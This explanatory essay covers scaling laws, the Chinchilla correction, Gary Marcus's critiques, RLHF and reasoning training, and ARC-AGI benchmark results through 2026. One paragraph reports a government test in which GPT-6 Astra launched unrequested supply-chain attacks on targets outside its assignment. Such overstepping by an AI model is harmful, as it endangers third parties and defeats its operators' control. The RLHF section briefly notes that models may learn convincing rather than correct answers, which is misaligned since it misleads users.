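Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that language models improve very regularly as they get larger. Without this regularity, the scaling hypothesis would be mostly speculation. They measured loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the network's size, its training data or the compute, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's exact width and depth made little difference.

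Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted a formula to their losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

- ***E*** is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Nobody can know for certain which word follows "My favourite colour is", so some loss always remains.
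- ***A*/*N*^α** is the extra loss from having a network of limited size. *N* is the number of weights, and the term shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. The exponent α sets how fast it shrinks.
- ***B*/*D*^β** is the extra loss from limited training, where *D* is the number of tokens the network has trained on.

The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,868, so the size term is 406.4/4,868, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,517, so the data term is 410.7/2,517, or 0.163. Adding both to 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94.

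Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so a model with ten times the weights and ten times the data needs a hundred times the compute. The table applies the formula to two such steps.

| Weights | Tokens | Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
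| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 6%. The typical (geometric average) probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, and even a perfect predictor would reach only 18.5%. The second hundredfold increase lowers the loss by half as much. Pessimists can fairly call these diminishing returns, but optimists can reply that each hundredfold increase removes about half of the remaining avoidable loss, and that the formula sets no point at which improvement stops.

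The formula helps developers decide how to divide extra compute between network size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed much of the difference to the earlier group's training schedule, which did not match the length of each run. DeepMind's Gopher model, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, was therefore much too large for its data. Chinchilla used about the same compute with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the data, and it clearly beat Gopher. This improvement is a good example of incremental progress because it needed neither more compute nor a new kind of network.

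Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per weight became a common rule of thumb. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule minimises loss only for a given training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained.

### The correction, and how far the law reaches

The constants DeepMind published for its formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of DeepMind's charts. With the published constants, the formula fitted these points badly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per weight, whereas DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, which was also the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

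The original work contained two mistakes. DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them, so it stopped before finding the best constants. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants as *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, the predicted loss falls from 1.97 for Chinchilla to 1.89 for the model with ten times the parameters and training data. This drop is smaller than with the original constants, and the minimum possible loss, *E*, is higher.

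The main conclusion still held, and the corrected constants agree much better with the 20-to-1 ratio. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check by reading the chart more precisely. It confirmed that model size and data should grow together, and that DeepMind had overstated its precision more than fortyfold.

The errors are a reminder that the scaling law is a curve fitted to data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes DeepMind's experiments well when fitted to all of them, but its predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated to larger amounts of compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such laws local empirical models because the slope can differ from one range to another. The largest models in DeepMind's fit had 16 billion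 weights, so the bottom row of the table is a long extrapolation. That row also requires 140 trillion tokens of text, and good text may run out well before compute does.

### Why a small fall in loss says little about abilities

With the published constants, the formula predicts nearly the same loss for Gopher (1.99) and Chinchilla (1.94). Yet Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

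The gains were also uneven. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four. It scored 67.2% in conceptual physics, compared with Gopher's 49.4%, but only 32.0% in college mathematics, compared with Gopher's 37.0%. The college mathematics test has only 100 questions, so a difference of five could easily be chance. Still, Chinchilla predicted every kind of text in a large collection better than Gopher did, including mathematical text, and nobody could have worked out from this which exam scores would improve.

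Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, partly because it averages over all tokens, most of which are easy or have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on doing arithmetic correctly, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer on those tokens rises from 10% to 90%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.001 × ln 9, or about 0.002. Slightly better guesses at punctuation could produce the same fall.

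The other reason is that many tasks require a series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a ten-step task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. A modest, steady improvement can therefore look as if a new ability has suddenly appeared.

The curve does not show that general intelligence will appear at a loss of 1.75 or any other value, nor does its flatness show that larger models gain little.

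### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus has been a persistent critic of this programme. His 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* lists ten problems and argues that many of them arise because neural networks do well on inputs close to their training examples but cannot extend a rule beyond them.

He illustrated this with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to output whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones. Given 1111 (15), for example, a network would answer 1110 (14). This is probably because every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the output for the last digit never had to switch on during training, and gradient descent taught it to stay off. A person would have noticed the rule "copy the input", which applies to any number.

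Larger systems of the time had similar weaknesses. Marcus cited a study of 16 question-answering networks in which adding an irrelevant sentence to the passage lowered average accuracy from 75% to 36%. He proposed keeping deep learning but combining it with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to variables and can therefore handle new values.

He had already written in 2018 that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". In Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that the scaling laws measured how well a model predicts words, which is different from comprehension. He added that the laws were only observations and might stop holding, like Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser computer chips. Research on models larger than GPT-3 already suggested that truthfulness, reasoning and common sense were improving less than fluency. When GPT-3 was given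 a story about someone who had added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

His other example was a 2021 competition at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, so memorising a map doesn't help. A purely symbolic program outscored the best deep-learning entry by three to one. This was a defeat for the reinforcement learning of the time, but it is much weaker evidence about language models, which bring knowledge of many games and stories to a new one.

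### How the objections have aged

By the usual measures, deep learning kept improving after 2022. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its later page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that progress was about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

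The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) estimated 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction that March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, more than 270 times GPT-4's figure. But in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It has too few long tasks to distinguish a 20-hour model from a 60-hour one, so these figures cannot show whether progress has since slowed or sped up.

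The table sorts Marcus's main claims by how they stand in late 2026.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning cannot pick up a concept from a definition in words | Failed | Language models can use an invented word once the prompt defines it |
| It cannot handle sentences nested inside other sentences | Failed | Ordinary training on text taught models grammar |
| It has little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether a polyester shirt would make a salad | Failed | Language models answer questions of this kind routinely |
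| It is hitting a wall | Failed | Epoch's index and METR's task lengths both kept rising |
| Scaling laws are observations that may cease to hold | Standing | Researchers who study the laws agree |
| Nobody can see how a network reaches its answers | Standing | Engineers know the training procedure but mostly not the calculation it produces |
| Its answers cannot be fully trusted | Standing | Failures persist in 2026 models |
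| It lacks genuine comprehension | Untestable as stated | No agreed test result would count as comprehension |
| It cannot generalise outside its training data | Untestable for the largest models as stated | Outsiders rarely know what the training data contained |

The last row matters most, because it contains his central objection. In 1997 Marcus knew exactly what was in his networks' training data, so he could test them on odd numbers, which it left out. A language model is trained on a large part of the internet, and a question that looks new may closely resemble thousands of others in that data. Marcus can attribute a correct answer to similar training examples, and the model's developers can respond to a failure by saying that the next version will do better. Experimenters can still test the objection by controlling the training data, as Marcus did, or by designing a problem that the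 training did not cover. The attacks on KataGo were a test of the second kind, which the program failed.

Marcus could also say that the fourth row is unfair to him. In 2022 the popular remedy was more data and larger networks, but much of the later progress came from other changes. Epoch dates the acceleration to April 2024, the same year that OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length. So the evidence refutes his essay's title more clearly than it refutes the narrower claim that scaling up prediction would not be enough.

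### His position now

Marcus has not changed his mind. According to R&D World, he told an audience at the Royal Society in October 2025 that the scaling trend had already begun to fade. He called language models "deeply flawed imitators" that people mistake for minds. As evidence he cited Llama 4, a disappointing model from Meta, and GPT-5, which he thought "just okay" after years of promises.

Llama 4 shows that one company can spend heavily and get a weak model. GPT-5 is a less persuasive example. Although it fell short of what its makers had led people to expect, it scored about eight points above o1, which was eight months older, on Epoch's index. That is a little below the recent rate of about 15 points a year but far from a standstill, and GPT-6 Astra added another 17 points in the following 13 months.

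His alternative is a modular system in which different mechanisms do different jobs, as he believes they do in the mind. He also doubts that AGI is the right goal for now. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, which does one thing extremely well. But AlphaFold 3 is largely a deep neural network, so it supports his case for specialised systems but not his case that deep learning needs to be combined with symbolic methods.

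Marcus was especially pleased by a message from Sutton, who praised him for arguing the limits of language models "again and again". The message is less of a public reversal than R&D World claims, because Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" already favored agents that make discoveries over agents that store them. Sutton doubts that imitating human text is the right way to use computation, but he has not joined Marcus in calling for built-in symbolic rules.

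### What developers added after 2020

GPT-3 learned almost entirely by predicting text. Developers have since added two more training stages, and the choice between readings (b) and (c) depends largely on whether these count as new ideas.

The first uses human feedback. A model trained only on prediction will continue a question in any plausible way, for instance with more questions. So developers show people two of its answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores. If answer 1 scores two points higher, this probability is about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores, usually with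 a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The change in training objective mattered more than a difference in size of over a hundredfold. Marcus's 2022 essay apparently mentions the same project, but only to quote an answer about the supposed benefits of eating a sock after meditation. He was right that the method did not stop models from making things up. Human judges reward answers that look right to them, so the model may learn to produce convincing answers whether or not they are correct.

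The second addition rewards long chains of reasoning, which the model writes out before giving a final answer. Developers train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises with known results or code that has to pass tests. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. With 1 point for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. Training makes the two successful chains more probable, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the six failures less probable, in proportion to 0.25. Over many problems the model learns habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. It also learns to use more computation on harder questions.

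Reinforcement learning depends heavily on pre-training. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, at least one of eight attempts will succeed with 90% probability. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, that probability is below 1%, and there is almost nothing for training to reward. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer that better pre-training makes the later stages faster because the model makes fewer mistakes as it tries things. A small fall in pre-training loss can therefore have a much larger effect after reinforcement learning.

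The case for calling these changes incremental is strong. Reinforcement learning is decades old and had already produced TD-Gammon and AlphaGo. The network is still a Transformer, gradient descent still adjusts its weights, and the computation runs on the same kind of chip. Trying many chains of reasoning and learning from the ones that succeed combines search with learning, the two methods that Sutton said would scale. The pessimists had also asked for different changes. In 2018 Marcus recommended symbolic hybrids, lessons from child psychology and systems that set their own goals, none of which describes what the developers did.

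On the other side, the new training changed the goal by rewarding correct answers. A network that only predicts text learns to write what people would probably write, including their mistakes, but with these rewards it can learn to reason better than the people who wrote that text. The scaling law does not cover this, because it relates size and data to prediction loss and has no term for rewards or time spent thinking. Pessimists had said that better prediction alone would not produce reliable reasoning, and the companies stopped relying on it alone. Written reasoning also looks somewhat like the symbol manipulation that Marcus wanted, since the model puts intermediate results into words and then works on those words. The resemblance is closer when the model runs a program to check those results.

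The incremental reading seems better supported. Both techniques follow from asking how to train a language model for something other than prediction, and researchers already had the tools. But the techniques' success counts against reading (a). Nobody knows how far prediction alone would have gone with the same money, because no company has tried it. The largest improvements came when developers scaled several things at once, after finding out which additions were worth scaling.

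### Uneven ability

Even the people who build these systems describe their abilities as uneven. In the interview that R&D World reports, Brockman put OpenAI at 70% to 80% of the way to AGI and said that new releases had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. He also called current technology "very jagged", saying it is superhuman at many tasks, such as writing code, but still can't do some basic things that people can. These figures are his impressions, and OpenAI has a great deal to gain from them.

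Training on checkable answers helps explain the pattern. A program can mark code and mathematics millions of times at little cost, but nobody can automatically mark advice or a decision whose results take a year to appear. Models have improved fastest where marking is easy. If this is the main cause, better ways of marking should make abilities more even. If models improve only at what developers find a way to mark, each new field will need its own effort, which would limit generality.

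Models are also a good deal less reliable than METR's headline figures suggest, because those figures describe tasks at which a model fails half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours, and a fatal mistake is equally likely at every moment of the work. It would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real mistakes are not spread so evenly, and a model that checks its work can recover from some of them. But the calculation shows how a model can often complete a day's work and still be unsuitable for a job that allows few errors. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

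The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated computer network, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%. Part of the increase may reflect skill, since a weaker model might attempt such an attack and fail. That explanation wouldn't make the model safer to rely on, and the result gives some support to Marcus's complaint that scaling improves systems' capabilities more than their trustworthiness.

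## The ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of learning something new

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a way to test systems on problems their training did not cover. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. For example, DeepMind's Atari agent needed hundreds of times as much practice as the human tester. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

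He expressed this as a formula. Without the weights he gives to different tasks and ways of teaching them, it is roughly

intelligence = the average, over many tasks, of *G*/(*P* + *E*).

*G* is how far the task goes beyond the training examples, *P* is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and *E* is the relevant information it gained from experience. Suppose two systems become equally good at a task with *G* = 0.5. If the first had *P* = 0.1 and *E* = 0.1, its ratio is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5. If the second had *P* = 0.2 and *E* = 0.8, its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. By this measure, the first system is five times as intelligent on this task.

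Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general procedure can find that program. As a practical substitute, Chollet created a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule, illustrated by only a few examples. Solving the puzzles requires only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry, and no language or factual knowledge.

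Under this definition, a system that could already do everything a person can would get little credit if it had needed a vast amount of training. That makes sense for someone who wants to know how a system will cope with the unexpected, but an employer might reasonably care only about what it can do.

### A puzzle and its solution

A puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the input of each pair into its output. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the outputs for one or more test inputs. Grids can be as large as 30 × 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

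In one puzzle from the first version, the inputs show green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. In the outputs, the black cells inside each loop have turned yellow, and everything else is unchanged. A solver can rule out the simpler rule of filling every gap between green cells, because some of the examples contain gaps that stay black where the line around them is open. The solver must then find the closed loops in the test input and colour their insides yellow.

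The solver gets two attempts at each test input, and a single wrong cell makes an answer wrong. If a system got each cell right independently with 99.9% probability, it would complete a 900-cell grid correctly only 41% of the time. A system that finds the exact rule and applies it reliably therefore has a large advantage over one whose grids only look about right.

### Two versions with still pictures

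Progress on the first version was slow for years. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the best entries in the first big competition, in 2020, mostly searched for programs. Their designers wrote a small language of grid operations, such as rotating a shape or filling an area, and the system looked for a combination that reproduced all the examples. This quickly becomes impractical as programs get longer, since 50 operations allow about 300 million five-step programs but nearly 10^17 ten-step ones.

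Making language models larger did little to raise scores until OpenAI trained them to reason at length. In December 2024 a preview of its o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. These results were the first strong evidence that deep learning could solve puzzles designed so that memorisation would not be enough, but the higher score required spending far more money on compute.

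ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but left out puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and included more puzzles with several interacting rules or a rule that depends on context. At least one untrained person solved each puzzle, though the average participant solved only about 60%. In May 2025 the released version of o3 scored 3.0%.

By that December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task, according to the review of the year by ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests. The company Poetiq reached 54% at about $30 per task by building a search procedure around an existing language model. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a later version of the system, in which the model writes a program for the puzzle and the system runs it, checks the result and fixes errors.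 The system then combines several independent runs. The puzzle's examples make this possible by providing an automatic check, which most real problems lack.

*OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto's July 2026 commentary, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both versions that month at a negligible cost per task. So the expensive search of 2025 was a temporary substitute for a better model.

### Games without instructions

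A static puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the solver has to get that information by acting. It enters a simple game with no instructions or stated goal, and has to explore, work out the rules and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. In one game, the player rotates a bucket and pours paint to reproduce a small picture in the corner of the screen.

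The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which rewards efficiency as well as success. Ten people who have never seen a game play it, and the second-best performance becomes the human baseline. For each level that an agent completes, its score is

(human actions / agent actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. An agent that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 therefore scores 1%, and one that needs 20 scores 25%. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has three levels with weights 1, 2 and 3. If an agent matches the person on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second and fails the third, it scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0)/6, or 25%.

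Squaring the ratio gives a low score to an agent that tries everything until something works. For the same reason, a score of 50% doesn't mean that the agent solved half the games. People solved all 135 environments, but a person who took one and a half times as many actions as the baseline player would score only 44%. The formula counts only actions in the game, so the time and money spent on thinking don't affect the score.

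At launch, the best reported score from a leading model was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. To find out why models did so badly, the foundation examined 160 runs by two slightly newer ones, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth step in the paint game that one action rotated the bucket and another poured the paint. But it never worked out that it should rotate the bucket before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout and wasted its moves as a result.

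This result supported pessimists such as Marcus. The models had learned individual facts about a game but failed to combine them into an understanding of how it worked, and games in their training data had misled them.

That changed in September, less than six months after the launch, when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize observed that Astra described unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the situation and plan moves. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, though the median player is an easier standard than the second-best of ten. A language model produced these rules and shorthand, yet they look much like the symbolic reasoning that Marcus says neural networks need.

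### One model, two scores

The same model also scored 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that determines what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. The organisers had deliberately kept theirs simple. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-built for that game, then 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% score mostly measured the harness builder's ingenuity.

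The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI objected in July that the official test software was unfair to its models. GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored 7.8%, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. But the software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its records. OpenAI ran the test with two features of its own programming interface. One kept the reasoning between steps, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The score rose to 38.3%.

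Chollet largely accepted the objection. He said that a harness should not be custom-made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but that general settings available to every customer were fair. He acknowledged that companies are harder to compare when each uses different settings, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

By September, ARC Prize was publishing two scores for Astra at several levels of reasoning effort. With the foundation's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's internal reasoning, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compacts long histories.

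| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. The gap between the Standard harness and the adapter is 45 points at high effort and 36 at maximum effort. Extra reasoning barely changed the score with the adapter but raised it a lot with the Standard harness, probably because the model had to put everything it would need later into its notes there. More effort also made the test cheaper, since the model finished the games in fewer actions.

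The Standard figure is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same help. The adapter figure is closer to what a customer can get from the product. Neither harness includes information about how a particular game works, so the 99.9% is a fair measure of whether Astra can learn these games with OpenAI's software, though it would be misleading as a measure of the model alone.

Later results show the same pattern for other models. The scores in the last three rows below come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a press report on the foundation's December announcement.

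| Model | Reported in 2026 | Official or Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

OpenAI said that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, and its announcement highlighted the model's score of 99.9%, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes. But OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and it published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of such work. Even a perfect score on unfamiliar games would not show whether a model meets that definition.

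ARC Prize likewise said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it designs each test to expose part of the remaining gap between AI and people. By this reasoning, a system that fails a test is not AGI, but no score can prove that a system is AGI, because it may still lack skills the test doesn't measure.

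### Four teams on four modest chips

The highest scores so far came from companies that can spend tens of thousands of dollars on a test. The foundation also runs a competition for open-source systems. These systems have no internet access during the evaluation, so they can't use GPT or Claude (ARC Prize, 2026).

Each entry for ARC-AGI-2 had 12 hours to solve 240 hidden puzzles on four L4 chips, each with 24 gigabytes of memory. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model with 27 billion weights, can produce about 490 tokens per second on these chips, or 21 million in 12 hours. The hidden puzzles contain about 340 test grids, which leaves about 62,000 tokens per grid. That is enough for one long attempt at each grid, but not two.

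The foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Four teams had passed the 85% target, compared with a winning score of 24.03% in 2025. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, ahead of Tufa Labs. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs beat Chen by 72.56% to 71.16%, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). NVIDIA's team scored 59.30%. The $700,000 main prize for ARC-AGI-3 remained unclaimed.

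Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. In a common form of test-time adaptation, the system trains briefly on each new puzzle before answering it. A few examples are far too little data for gradient descent, so the system makes more by rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping their colours. Combining the eight rotations and reflections with the 362,880 ways of rearranging nine colours turns one pair of grids into about 2.9 million. Someone has to know that these changes preserve the puzzle's rule. They do in most ARC puzzles, but the same changes could alter the meaning of a road sign.

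The difficulty in the games is remembering what has happened and drawing the right conclusions. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the paper prize for giving a model its complete history and letting it search that history with code. ARC Prize describes a framework from Duke, PRO-LONG, that works this way and also reduces the number of tokens the model uses.

In a more elaborate method, the model writes a program that simulates the game. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent maintains one file for the game's rules, one for reading the screen into the simulation and one for planning. When it gets stuck or loses, the system tells it to simplify the program before continuing. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes how to check such a simulation without making more moves in the game.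 The agent replays its past actions in the simulation, and every prediction has to match what happened. Passing this check doesn't prove that the rules are right, because several sets of rules may fit the same history but predict different results for the next move. A capable agent may manage with a written hypothesis and a few throwaway programs, so it is unclear how much of this structure is necessary.

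The competition shows that near-perfect performance on ARC-AGI-2 no longer takes much computation at the time of solving. It is weaker evidence about the total computation needed, because the budget doesn't include the training of the open models that entrants start from. Other developers trained those models on enormous amounts of text, using far larger machines. An entrant who fits such a model onto four L4s is making efficient use of that earlier computation.

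### Very small networks

Systems that did not use a language model give better evidence on whether ideas can replace compute. The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model of 2025, which had about 7 million weights, a ten-thousandth as many as Chinchilla. ARC Prize reported that it solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2.

The network keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats the cycle up to 16 times. Because it reuses the same weights at every step, a small network can carry out a long calculation. Training takes about three days on four H100s. Even if the chips ran at full speed throughout, they would perform only about 10^21 FLOP, a twenty-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

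Its 8% was well above the 3.0% that o3 had scored a few months earlier, so for a short time a cleverly designed model trained on puzzles did better than a leading language model trained on a large part of the internet. CompressARC used no training data except the puzzle it was solving. It trains a new network for each puzzle to find a short description of the grids, on the theory that the shortest description will capture the rule. It scored 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 but only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

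In 2026, a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is an impressive gain for small networks, though larger systems had already passed 90%.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents AlexNot, a program that uses no neural networks. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (16 of 120) at $0.000035 per puzzle, using 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. Case and Danger compare this with the top 2025 scores on the private puzzles, but anyone building a program can study the public puzzles, while competitors could not see the private ones. Their more convincing result is that AlexNot and the winning neural network of 2025 together scored 31.53%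 on the competition leaderboard. They present AlexNot as a demonstration of what symbolic reasoning can add, and do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

These results support a limited version of McCarthy's view that ideas matter more than hardware. A good idea can save an enormous amount of compute on a narrow task. But none of these systems comes close to the language models' scores on ARC-AGI-2, and each can do only what its designers set it up to do. The Tiny Recursive Model, for example, can't read a sentence. Its design might also work at a larger scale and on broader tasks, but testing that would take another, much more expensive experiment.

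### Was the skill bought?

Optimists can point out that critics of deep learning had chosen this test. Chollet designed the puzzles to resist memorisation, and for years he cited low scores as evidence that larger language models would not be enough. Deep learning still passed, on hidden puzzles and hidden games, mainly through longer reasoning, reinforcement learning and better memory management. These all fit reading (b), scaling plus incremental changes.

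Pessimists reply that this is buying skill. ARC-AGI-2 comes with 1,000 public training puzzles, from which a developer can generate millions of similar ones. Companies rarely say how much of this they do. After enough practice on the format, a hidden puzzle may be new only in its details. The Decoder called the test another casualty of "relentless AI optimization", and Poetiq's cost of $30 per puzzle fits that description.

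The best evidence for this view is that whenever the format changed, models' abilities carried over poorly from one kind of new problem to another, as Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence would predict. In the month that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, its official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%. A person who can solve ARC-AGI-2's harder static puzzles rarely finds ARC-AGI-3's games baffling.

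But part of that drop comes from how the tests are made. Their designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models, so every version will start with low scores as long as any such tasks exist. Some of the drop also comes from the harness, since the same model scored 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning.

Models have caught up faster with each new version of the test, which is evidence against the pessimists' view. They took five years to score above 85% on ARC-AGI-1, about 16 months on ARC-AGI-2 and a little over five months on ARC-AGI-3, counting the adapter score. Targeted training could also explain this trend if companies have become faster at it. But training on a format is harder when every game has its own rules and goals, and Astra's method of writing down the rules of a game would be useful well beyond this test.

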